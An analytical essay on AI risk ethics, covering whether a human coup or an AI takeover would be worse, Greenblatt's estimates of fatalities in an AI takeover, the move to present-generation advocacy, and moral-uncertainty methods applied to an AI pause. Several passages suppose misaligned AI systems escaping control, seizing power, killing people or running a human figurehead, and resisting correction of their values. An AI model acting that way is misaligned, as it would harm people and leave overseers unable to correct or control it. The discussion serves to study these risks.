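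The people most able to stage a coup may also be able to remove the safeguards against one. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think no single person could remove certain protections, such as government oversight of companies. They also argue that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could help if they are in place early enough. Powerful people have a selfish reason to agree to safeguards now, since none of them knows who would end up in control.

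Fear of a coup can also make people want power. A commenter suggested that cynical leaders would respond to that fear by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but advises most people not to work on it directly yet, because badly executed plans could backfire.

### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI one?

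Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, partly because he expects AI systems to have better values than people on average. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in people when they were advantageous. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI system's actions, and even its thinking, far more closely than society watches anyone.

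But the comparison is between the AI systems and people who would seize power, and these may be much worse than average. This could matter more for AI, because AI values are harder to predict than human ones. Suppose that when values are scored out of 100, AI systems average 70 with a standard deviation of 30, humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and both follow a bell curve. If only those scoring below 40 would seize power, the AI systems that did so would average about 24 and the humans about 35.

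Davidson raises this objection but thinks it is too simple, because an AI system could reject human control and still have fairly good goals. Althaus and Baumann also warn that the people who seize power may be unusually cruel, and Davidson thinks sadism and revenge are less likely in an AI system. He gives a lot of weight to competence too, because a very intelligent system would be less likely to blunder into a disastrous conflict, though a human ruler who took AI advice might also avoid such conflicts.

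Davidson admits his optimism about AI values depends on current training methods. Future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success far more than kindness. Commenters on his note thought this could give them goals that people would find alien. One pointed out that systems in experiments often learn the wrong goal, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents adds to this worry.

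The same commenter argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Once people are fed and safe, most of what they want comes from other people, whether that is love, admiration or fear, so a human ruler would have a reason to keep others alive. A critic replied that past conquerors also needed other people's help, and that without this need Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity and replaced them with AI companions he liked better.

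Others are more hopeful about how rulers with unlimited power would behave. Many of history's worst rulers acted from greed or fear of losing their position, and a ruler with complete security and vast wealth would have neither motive. Such a ruler could also be generous at almost no cost. Davidson makes a similar point about people who behave badly because they benefit from it. But security wouldn't restrain a ruler who enjoys cruelty, and it might remove their last reason to hide it.

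Davidson's conclusion is therefore more convincing about the worst rulers than about typical ones. A typical human ruler would at least understand why happiness and friendship are worth having, but nobody can yet be sure that an AI system that has escaped its developers' control would.

### How many people an AI takeover would kill

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AI systems take over, about half of the people then alive will die on average. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25 percent. He counts people as dead if AI systems rewire their minds against their will so thoroughly that they become different people.

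The largest danger in his estimate is industrial growth. AI systems might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and people would die as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. An AI system that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them.

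Greenblatt puts the chance of at least this slight concern at 85 percent. He allows a 20 percent chance that it wouldn't be enough, for instance because rival AI systems were racing each other or because saving people was too low a priority for them to act on. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that slight concern saves people from industrial growth. After also allowing for stronger concern, he puts the chance that growth causes extinction at 15 percent.

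AI systems might also kill people to make a takeover succeed, which adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, or because they actively want people dead, which adds about 4. He expects about 35 percent of people to die in the 75 percent of takeovers that humanity survives, so the average share killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

These are Greenblatt's guesses, and he calls them speculative. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI system slightly concerned about humans wouldn't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI system might slightly prefer to save the Earth but want an extra galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means being willing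 to give up that small share, as people often are. He said even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

The reply explains what he means, but not why an AI system would have this kind of concern. Another commenter put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction far more likely. A third critic thought a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, because people would fight back once the oceans started to boil. That critic expected 89 percent of people to die on average. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* was closer to Greenblatt, putting the chance of billions of deaths nearer 50 percent than 99.

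Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't change what people do, because humanity would lose control of the future either way. That is reasonable on the total view, but for someone who counts only people alive now, the difference between 25 and 90 percent dying is more than five billion deaths.

Access to medicine may also matter more to people alive today than survival does. If half of them survived an AI takeover and the AI systems gave the survivors the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, the average would be 700 years per person. A dictator who killed nobody but kept life-extending medicine from everyone else would leave them with 40 years each. If the years were equally good, the AI takeover would be much better for people alive today, and the top two outcomes in the person-affecting column would swap places.

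### What would reverse the total view's ranking

The duration of human rule can change the total view's ranking by itself. In the table, human rule is worth 28 and an AI civilisation 20, although permanent human rule is worth only 10. Human rule comes out ahead because of the 20 percent chance that it ends. If that chance is only 5 percent, its value falls to

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5,

and human rule drops below both kinds of AI takeover. The tipping point is a chance of about 11 percent. Nothing about the ruler's character or the welfare of AI systems has to change.

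In this calculation, a dictatorship that ends is almost harmless, because even ten thousand years is a tiny part of a billion-year future. This result rests on the assumption that the society that follows is as good as one that never had a dictator.

Human dictatorships have always ended, though AI could make one last much longer. Even then, a ruling group might split, or choose to share power once it felt secure. An AI takeover seems less likely to end this way, since the AI systems would have little reason to hand control back.

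The ranking also depends on the likely rulers' values. Suppose some permanent rulers would create as much misery as a good future would contain happiness, so their rule has a value of −100, while rule by the others has a value of 10. With the original 20 percent chance that their rule ends, human rule is worse than an AI takeover if more than about 9 percent of permanent rulers are this bad, and worse than extinction if more than about 32 percent are. One LessWrong writer who is optimistic about secure power still puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 percent, a range that reaches the first threshold.

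On the total view, the ranking also depends on the AI civilisation's welfare. Both AI takeovers rank above human rule if that civilisation is worth more than 28, and below extinction if it contains more misery than happiness. Someone with a person-affecting view can ignore that welfare, but has to consider how the new rulers would treat people who are already alive.

### Alignment work and checks on power

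Some work reduces both kinds of takeover. Audits can reveal an AI system's loyalty to a company's head as well as harmful goals of its own, and good security protects against insiders, foreign spies and AI systems that try to escape. People who rank the outcomes differently can therefore agree to fund this work. In his announcement of *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that the danger of coups could persuade people to support slowing AI development if evidence of misalignment remains weak.

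Other alignment work can make a coup easier. A system that obeys its operators completely won't take over by itself, but it will help them take over if they ask. Developers could instead train systems to refuse illegal orders and to resist attempts to remove that refusal. Commenters on *AI-Enabled Coups* disagreed about how strong this resistance should be, because a system that firmly protects its values may also resist attempts to correct mistakes in them. Systems could accept routine corrections from their developers but refuse to help anyone seize power, although developers would need to test how reliably this works.

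Davidson argues that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, preventing coups would deserve more effort because so few people work on it. A commenter argued the opposite, that preventing a coup could do harm. If an AI takeover loses 100 units of value and a human takeover loses 10, a coup that removes all risk of an AI takeover is an improvement whenever that risk is above 10 percent.

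The replies gave several reasons to doubt that a coup would offer such protection. Because most people would oppose the coup, its leader would have to trust AI systems with little human supervision, and misaligned systems could use the chance to take power themselves. If the systems handed power to the leader instead, that would suggest alignment was going fairly well and the risk of an AI takeover was already low. A coup in one country might not stop an international race either. The AI systems might also leave a human leader in office as a front while they gathered more power.

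The ranking also affects whether a single state-run AI project looks safer than several competing companies. One project could end the race between companies in its own country and give researchers more time for safety work. But it would give a few officials exclusive access to the most capable systems, which is how the fictional coup begins. Other countries might respond by speeding up their own projects.

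Suppose a state project lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of lasting rule by a small group by 10. The project is an improvement only if an AI takeover is the worse outcome. With the table's numbers, an AI takeover loses 80 units on the total view and rule by the group loses 72, so the project is slightly better than no project. If the group's rule has only a 5 percent chance of ending, the loss from it rises to 85.5 units and the project is slightly worse than no project. A suffering-focused thinker would want stronger evidence before supporting the project, because even a small increase in the chance of a sadistic ruler could outweigh the benefit.

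Much depends on who can check the project from outside. One commenter would accept this much power only under United Nations control, because otherwise people outside the leading country would have no say, even if its democracy survived. A less ambitious safeguard would divide control of the project between several institutions and give independent auditors access to its most capable systems. Other people would then have a chance to find out if a director built loyalty to himself into those systems.

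## The move to present-generation arguments in advocacy and funding

People with different moral views can support much of the same safety work, so campaigners and funders can partly choose which reasons to give for it. In 2022, many of them still used longtermism to introduce AI risk. By 2026, their best-known public statements were about dangers that could arrive within a few years. The main organisations' stated values have changed much less than their language.

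### What funders and advisers say about their own work

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest private funder of AI safety. It was writing about "global catastrophic risks", meaning worldwide disasters whether or not they would affect the far future, before it had its own blog. It adopted longtermist labels later. When Alexander Berger became co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy separated his causes, which aimed at verifiable results "within our lifetimes", from causes aimed at the "very long-run future". It also had a team called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

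By late 2023, Open Philanthropy had renamed this team Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which was partly a return to its earlier vocabulary.

Open Philanthropy's next two name changes had other purposes. It renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to "Navigating Transformative AI" because some people had wrongly concluded that it opposed AI in general. It said that its views on losing control of AI had not changed and that the vast majority of its AI grants would still go towards preventing catastrophes. It also expressed interest in work on "better futures", which fits longtermism better than it fits concern for people alive today.

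In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to show that it now helps many donors. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it said that its mission and values had not changed. By then it had directed more than $4 billion, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, and outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice, mostly to global health. Private funding for AI safety has also grown quickly, but we can't tell from the totals whether donors gave for the sake of living people or future ones.

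80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AI in March 2025. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it explained that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant, and that people had done fairly little to reduce them. Both longtermists and people who give moral weight only to those alive today could accept these reasons. Asked about the change, Binksmith wrote that the organisation still included non-human sentient beings in its definition of impact and didn't plan to stop.

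### What the open letters leave out

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't include a reason why extinction would be bad, so people could sign it out of concern for their children or for trillions of possible descendants.

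More than 50,000 people later signed a Future of Life Institute letter, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The letter calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Both conditions concern what people think at the time, and neither limits how long the ban could last.

Employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. They warned that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter does not mention extinction or future generations. Fortune (2026) called its wording "notably careful and slightly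 vague", and suggested that the signatories might have had the Trump administration's unpredictable AI policy in mind.

Signatories could add comments. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the public list as it stood on the first day, with 1,134 names and 70 comments. Many comments were about loss of control, cyberattacks or the race between companies. Only one of the first 50, by Klaudia Krawiecka, a security engineer at Meta, appealed to future generations.

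The commenters also want different things from a slowdown. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Vie McCoy sided with people who want to eliminate death and disease, and promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever" (statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

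### Alexander's case for leaving longtermism out

The writer Scott Alexander had recommended this kind of message four years earlier. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022), he cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. If it arrived by then and went wrong, it could kill most readers under 50 and everyone they know. They have a strong reason to worry about AI even if they don't think people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. Alexander also wanted sceptics to argue about whether the risk was real, which he thought mattered more than whether anyone can predict the far future.

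Alexander accepted that longtermists and people who count only the living can favor different choices. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If only the living count, each option is worth 100 million lives. A longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. But Alexander said he had to invent the certain rescue of a billion people to make the two options equal, and he doubted that such choices arise in real life.

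The forecaster Eli Lifland replied that donors face a similar choice all the time. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test shows whether safety work is worth its cost to Americans, but a donor also needs to know whether another charity would do more good. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland compared the cost of saving one present life, or doing an equal amount of good for animals:

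| Cause | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Pandemic risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

The AI figure assumes that spending $3 billion over 30 years would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. That would save eight million lives on average. AI ranks first in the table, but Lifland thinks the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, so he treats the causes as roughly equal.

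A commenter on Lifland's post added that the best projects get money first, and guessed that later donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars. Dividing the benefit by 10 raises the cost to $3,750 per life saved, still slightly below the cost through global health, and dividing it by 100 raises the cost to $37,500, more than eight times the global health figure. This objection is stronger now that AI safety has far more money than it had in 2022, although a higher or nearer risk would lower the cost per life.

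Alexander answered that ordinary people would not compare the deaths of everyone they love with bigger cages for chickens. He's probably right, but donors who want to do the most good do make such comparisons. He also said that his own longtermism came down to a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths, which is a reason that goes beyond the welfare of people alive today.

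### Long delays and lasting safety

Longtermists and people focused on the present disagree more about waiting to launch AI than about giving. One commenter on Alexander's post imagined an AI system with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone, which a century of waiting would reduce to one in a quadrillion. The commenter thought that someone focused on the present would launch and a longtermist would wait. With these numbers, both should launch. If the future would last a billion years, the extra safety would save about nine hours of it in expectation, while waiting would use up a hundred years.

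The same holds for larger risks. Suppose a century's delay cuts the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. For a steady billion-year future, that reduction is worth 90 million years. On the undiscounted total view, the delay is therefore well worth it unless other dangers bring more than about a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year. But almost everyone alive today would die before the launch. If success would give them the lifespans Bostrom assumes, they should strongly prefer to launch now and take the 10 percent risk.

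Replying to Alexander, MacAskill warned that people who joined the cause out of concern for themselves might notice how much they could gain from a successful launch, decide that the risk was small by comparison, and start campaigning for faster AI. Bostrom's 2026 calculations show that such a person could be right.

Another commenter pointed out that longtermists need the risk to fall to a low level and stay there, because a disaster in 300 years would still destroy most of the future. Someone who cares only about people alive today needs the risk to stay low only for those people's lifetimes.

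### How the public judges extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied these judgements in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British and American public and British universities. They asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. The 23 percent cited earlier thought that going from 80 percent to everyone was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80 percent.

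That share rose to 44 percent when the victims were zebras, and to 47 percent when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. The immediate deaths of humans seem to distract people from what extinction would prevent. Prompts about the long-term future also raised the share, so many people do care about it when reminded of it.

Caviola and colleagues asked about population ethics more directly in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought creating happy people was good rather than neutral, and creating unhappy people was bad. They also thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. They favored both higher total welfare and higher average welfare, even when raising the average meant adding suffering people to a world where the existing people suffered more.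 When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to the total.

The public neither cares only about people alive now nor holds the total view. Alexander's message appeals to what people notice first, but most people wouldn't find it strange for a campaigner to mention future generations too.

There is little evidence about how well the messages themselves work. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill described tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". One of the three most successful messages was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". A commenter noted that the other two were mainly about risk. None of the three was about AI. When people rated about ten threats by how much the government should prepare for them, AI came last. Those tests predate ChatGPT, so the low rating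 for AI may be out of date. In late 2023, a Rethink Priorities researcher told a critic of the new language that they knew of no study that directly compared longtermist messages with messages about catastrophe.

### Why the language changed

That critic guessed in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) that worries about public relations explained almost all of the change. Other possible explanations are that people's moral views changed and that they came to expect dangerous AI sooner.

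There is little sign that moral views have changed. Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours both say their values are the same, and one commenter on *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* thought longtermism still clearly mattered to how Open Philanthropy set priorities. The people taking part did change. A technical AI safety researcher told Barnes he was wrong to assume that everyone doing the work was a longtermist, because the researcher was not one and expected more non-longtermists to join.

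Shorter forecasts are a better-supported explanation, because people gave them as a reason at the time. 80,000 Hours gave them as the main reason for its new focus. Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that dropped "Longtermism" from its name, argued in *EA and Longtermism* (2023) that outreach should rely less on both ideas. In what appears to be her reply to Barnes, she said that shorter forecasts had moved her substantially towards talking about global catastrophic risks. If a disaster is expected in 2030 rather than 2100, most of the people it threatens are already alive. But shorter forecasts can't be the whole explanation, since Alexander made his case when Cotra's even-odds date was still 30 years away.

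Persuasion clearly played a part too. Alexander openly discussed how to win people over, and Open Philanthropy wanted to correct a false impression of its AI work. Zabel denied that public relations was her main motive. She pointed out that she had drafted her post in the summer of 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major longtermist donor, collapsed and damaged the movement's reputation. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, made the same denial. The group had renamed one of its cause areas "reducing global catastrophic risks" so that donors could support the same work for different reasons.

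Two reasons for the move to present-generation arguments are that forecasts put the danger sooner and that appeals to self-interest are persuasive. These are hard to separate, because a nearer danger also makes those appeals more persuasive. Together they explain the move better than a change in moral beliefs does.

### Giving reasons other than one's own

Barnes thought it was probably wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason while wanting them to do it for another, without telling them. A commenter replied more harshly, arguing that it is very misleading to tell people AI might kill them and everyone they know if the speaker gives serious weight only to disasters that leave no survivors and would do little about one that killed nearly everyone.

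Persuading people with reasons other than one's own can also lead them to the wrong action. MacAskill's example is a campaign that asks people to eat less meat for their health. They may give up beef and eat more chicken, which is worse for animals because a chicken provides so much less meat than a cow.

The best defence is that a reason can be true and sufficient without being the speaker's main one. A longtermist who tells a 30-year-old that AI might kill her gives her accurate information about something she cares about. Alexander added that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so. Lifland wanted still more openness with people choosing a career in AI safety, because they need to understand why they are doing the work.

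Whether the defence succeeds depends on what the campaigner is asking for. Concern for living people is often enough to justify a larger safety budget. But it doesn't justify a one-year pause that would lower a 10 percent risk by only 0.1 percentage points, because people alive today need a reduction of roughly 0.6 points to break even. A longtermist could still favour that pause, but would mislead people by telling them it was in their own interest.

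*Pacing the Frontier* raises a different problem because its signatories agreed on a request but not on how bad the danger is. Nate Soares complained that it opened with AI's benefits when experts put the chance of destroying civilisation anywhere from 2 percent to more than 90 percent. He said engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge's safety would not begin by promising better commutes. Zvi agreed that the opening was too soft but defended the ambiguous wording because it let people sign if they wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown but weren't yet ready to call for one. Signatories' comments on the public list also limited how far the shared wording could mislead readers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive" the world must coordinate to slow down, while Nate Kratzer of Meta wrote that good outcomes were the most likely.

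## One pause decision under rival moral views

A developer can launch an advanced AI system now, with a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, or spend a year on safety work to reduce that risk to 9 percent before launching. The table shows the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest fall in risk that would justify the wait, in percentage points.

| Moral view | Break-even reduction | Is 10 to 9 percent enough? |
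|---|---|---|
| People alive now, 2.5% die each year | 2.2 | No |
| Same, with a 3% discount rate | 1.9 | No |
| Same, and life after launch is twice as good | 3.4 | No |
| People alive now, 0.75% die each year, no discounting | 0.6 | Yes |
| Total view, no discounting | 0.0000001 | Yes |
| Total view, 0.5% discount rate | 0.45 | Yes |
| Suffering-focused view | No fixed figure | Depends on the worst case |

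The figures for people alive now follow from the timing model in Bostrom's 2026 paper, but the fourth row uses the actual death rate. The undiscounted figure for the total view follows from Bostrom's 2003 estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

### Why two of the figures differ by 20 million times

The first figure in the table is about 20 million times the undiscounted figure for the total view because a year's wait loses a much larger share of the possible benefit. In Bostrom's model, one living person in 40 dies during the year and loses almost everything a successful launch would have given them. If the future lasts a billion years, the same wait loses a billionth of its benefit under the total view. One fortieth is 25 million times one billionth, and most of the remaining difference is rounding. The number of future people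 cancels out of the calculation, so it doesn't contribute to the gap.

The gap is much smaller under different assumptions. If other dangers give humanity a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, it falls from a factor of 20 million to a factor of about 24.

Pure time preference nearly closes the gap. At the UK Treasury's rate of 0.5 percent, someone who holds the total view would support a one-year pause if it cut the risk by at least 0.45 percentage points. Someone who counts only the living, doesn't discount and uses the actual death rate would need a cut of at least 0.6 points. Despite their different population ethics, they would disagree about the pause only if it cut the risk by an amount between those figures.

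### Why the suffering-focused figure has no fixed sign

In the earlier suffering-focused example, expected suffering was 1 unit after a successful launch, 5 after an ordinary failure and 1,000 in the worst case.

With these invented values, a pause that lowers the chance of the worst case by one in 100,000 is worthwhile even if it raises the risk of ordinary failure by up to 0.25 percentage points. If the pause instead raises the chance of the worst case by one in 10,000, for example by leaving two equally strong rivals able to threaten each other, it has to lower the risk of ordinary failure by about 2.5 points to be worthwhile.

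If an ordinary failure would leave an empty universe, a pause that lowers the chance of the worst case by one in 100,000 is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of failure by less than about one percentage point.

### Acting on the most likely view

People making this decision may not know which moral view is correct. The simplest response is to act on whichever view seems most likely, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory.

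Suppose someone has 40 percent credence (degree of confidence) in counting only people alive now, 30 percent in the undiscounted total view and 30 percent in the total view with a 0.5 percent discount rate. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent, they would launch now if they acted on their favourite theory, the one they have most credence in, even though 60 percent of their credence is in views that favour the pause. If they counted the two versions of the total view as one theory, it would become their favourite and they would pause instead.

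Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, object to My Favourite Theory on these grounds and doubt that there is one correct way to divide moral views into separate theories. They add that people who follow My Favourite Theory have no reason to find out what other theories recommend, even theories they think are almost as likely to be true as their favourite.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

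Another approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view supports it. The decision-maker scores each option on each view, multiplies each score by their credence in that view, adds the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Greaves and Ord call their version expected moral value.

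The scores need a common scale. A natural choice is to treat a year of good life for someone alive today as equally valuable on both views. The views then disagree only about whether future people also count.

At the actual death rate, both views favour the one-year pause. At Bostrom's death rate, people alive now would lose about 17 expected years of life each from the pause, or 136 billion years for eight billion people. Both views count this loss, but the total view also counts an expected gain for future people of 1 percent of all the years they might live. The pause is better overall if this gain, multiplied by one's credence in the total view, is more than 136 billion years.

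| Future people | Expected gain from the pause, in years of life | Credence in the total view needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion at a time for 10,000 years | 800 billion | 17% |
| 8 billion at a time for a million years | 80 trillion | 0.17% |
| 8 billion at a time for a billion years | 80 quadrillion | 1 in 590,000 |
| 10^23 at a time for a billion years | 10^30 | 1 in 7 × 10^18 |

The number of future people canceled out when the total view was considered alone, but it matters here because this method compares how much future people gain with how much living people lose.

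Greaves and Ord reach a similar result with a different example. In it, the present generation can give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They suppose that humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century, or 70 trillion future people in total. Reducing the risk adds 700 million of those lives on average, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives. The net gain on the total view is therefore 693 million lives, which is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. The sacrifice is worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of their credence in the person-affecting view.

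They claim that, in general, the total view "overpowers" its rivals given any nonzero credence in it, if the future population is large enough. The stakes on the total view grow without limit as that population grows, while the case for taking the risk on the average and person-affecting views stays bounded.

This claim needs a qualification for critical-level views, which count an added life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a threshold. Someone with 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a critical-level view should act as if they had 50 percent credence in a view with a threshold one-fifth as high. If most future lives fell below that lower threshold, a large future would be a reason against reducing the risk. Greaves and Ord think future lives would probably be good enough to avoid this result.

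### The choice of scale

The stakes can be enormous on suffering-focused views too. Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that asymmetric views can be unbounded, as the total view is.

Suppose a successful launch leads to a future in which 99 percent of people are happy and 1 percent are miserable, while a failed launch leaves nobody alive. On the total view, a year of misery counts as much as a year of happiness, whereas on the suffering-focused view it counts 1,000 times as much, the higher of Gloor's two figures. Extra safety is therefore good on the total view and bad on the suffering-focused view.

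If a happy year has the same value on both views, the loss from the pause on the suffering-focused view is about nine times the gain on the total view. The pause is then worthwhile only if one's credence in the total view is more than about nine times one's credence in the suffering-focused view. If instead a miserable year has the same value on both views, the pause is worthwhile unless one's credence in the suffering-focused view is more than 100 times one's credence in the total view.

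Neither moral view determines which scale is right. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and some doubt that such comparisons are possible. The problem is less serious when comparing the total view with the view that counts only the living, because they share an account of what makes a life good.

### Whether a small credence should decide

Many people will find it hard to accept that a view they think is almost certainly false should determine what they do. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of ways to handle moral uncertainty, gives the example of someone with a tiny credence that cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. If that person maximised expected choiceworthiness, that credence would determine every decision they made about a forest.

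Greaves and Ord compare their result with two familiar cases. One is Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you an enormous reward. However little you believe him, he can always offset your doubt by promising more, yet handing over the wallet seems foolish. The other is house insurance, which is sensible even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1 percent.

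They think extinction risk is more like insurance. The total view is a serious position with many expert supporters, so they think a fair-minded person should probably give it at least 1 percent credence. They also note that most people already think extinction would be very bad, so the recommendation isn't repugnant. But they admit that it would not be unreasonable to reject the whole method because of results like this one.

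The comparison works well for part of the table. If people live on Earth for another million years, a credence of 1 percent is more than enough to justify the pause, so someone who refuses to act on a credence of one in 7 × 10^18 can still favour it. If the future lasts only 10,000 years, a credence of 1 percent is far too low to justify the pause.

### Giving the views an equal say

Variance normalisation rescales each view's scores so that they have the same spread across the options, which limits how far one view can outweigh another. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to the related idea of variance voting.

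When the only options are launching now and pausing for a year, rescaling makes the difference between them equally large on every view. The choice then follows the view with more credence, so it follows the total view only if that view has more than 50 percent credence.

The result changes if there is a third option, such as a century-long moratorium that would lower the risk to 1 percent, but almost everyone alive now would die before the launch, after living another 40 years on average. Normalising the scores means subtracting each view's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

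| Option | Expected years, people alive now | Chance of a long future | Normalised score, people alive now | Normalised score, total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,260 | 90% | 0.72 | −0.83 |
| One-year pause | 1,243 | 91% | 0.69 | −0.58 |
| Century-long moratorium | 40 | 99% | −1.41 | 1.41 |

If one's credence in the total view is below about 11 percent, launching now has the highest expected score. Between 11 and 51 percent the one-year pause is best, and above that the moratorium is best.

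Someone with 30 percent credence in the total view should therefore launch immediately if there are two options, but pause for a year if there are three, even though they would never choose the third. The third option matters because it adds a possible loss of over 1,200 years to the scale for people alive now, which makes a loss of 17 years look trivial. Greaves and Ord identify this dependence on the set of options as a weakness of such methods. One could normalise over every possible option instead, but it's hard to say which options that would include. Greaves and Ord don't settle whether the total view would overpower its rivals in realistic cases under these methods.

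### A parliament of moral views

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. On this approach, the right choice is the one the parliament would make.

Suppose 70 percent of the delegates represent people alive now and 30 percent represent the total view. In a simple majority vote, the first group would always win and choose to launch immediately. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

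If all three options are available and both groups vote for their favourites, there is a 70 percent chance of an immediate launch and a 30 percent chance of a century-long moratorium. On average, this gives people alive now 894 more years and humanity a 92.7 percent chance of a long future. Suppose a three-year pause would lower the risk to 7 percent. People alive now could then expect about 1,211 more years, even at Bostrom's death rate, and humanity's chance of a long future would be 93 percent. Both groups would be better off, so the delegates should agree on this pause before the vote.

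Each group only has to compare the deal with what it would get from the vote, so neither has to compare a year of life on one view with a year on the other. The deal still depends on which options are available, though. If the moratorium weren't an option, the vote would be between launching now and pausing for a year, and would give humanity a 90.3 percent chance of a long future. The majority would then have no reason to offer a three-year pause.

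A parliament may also be a better model for a group than for one person. Rethink Priorities points out that charities and moral communities contain people who control resources and can bargain with one another. It's odder to imagine one person's beliefs doing this, especially beliefs that the person thinks are probably false. Any such model also needs a rule about whether delegates can make threats.

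### What Rethink Priorities found

Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets users compare these methods for charitable giving. Users choose moral views, assign a credence to each, and select from 19 hypothetical projects. The tool scores each project by whom it helps, when they live, what kind of good it does and how risky it is. It then shows how different voting, bargaining and averaging methods would divide the money.

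Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey of effective altruists to create a parliament in which two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, a quarter of them negative utilitarians, who give weight only to preventing suffering. The parliament divided money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk, with these results:

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mostly catastrophic risks |
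| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes |
| Bargaining over shares of the budget | The widest spread of causes |

In a second test, the researchers considered an imaginary project to warn the public about existential threats and win support for safety laws. When they made its benefits ten times as large, it became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and one form of bargaining, but not under approval voting. Its score didn't change on the view that counts only people alive now, because the extra benefits went to future people.

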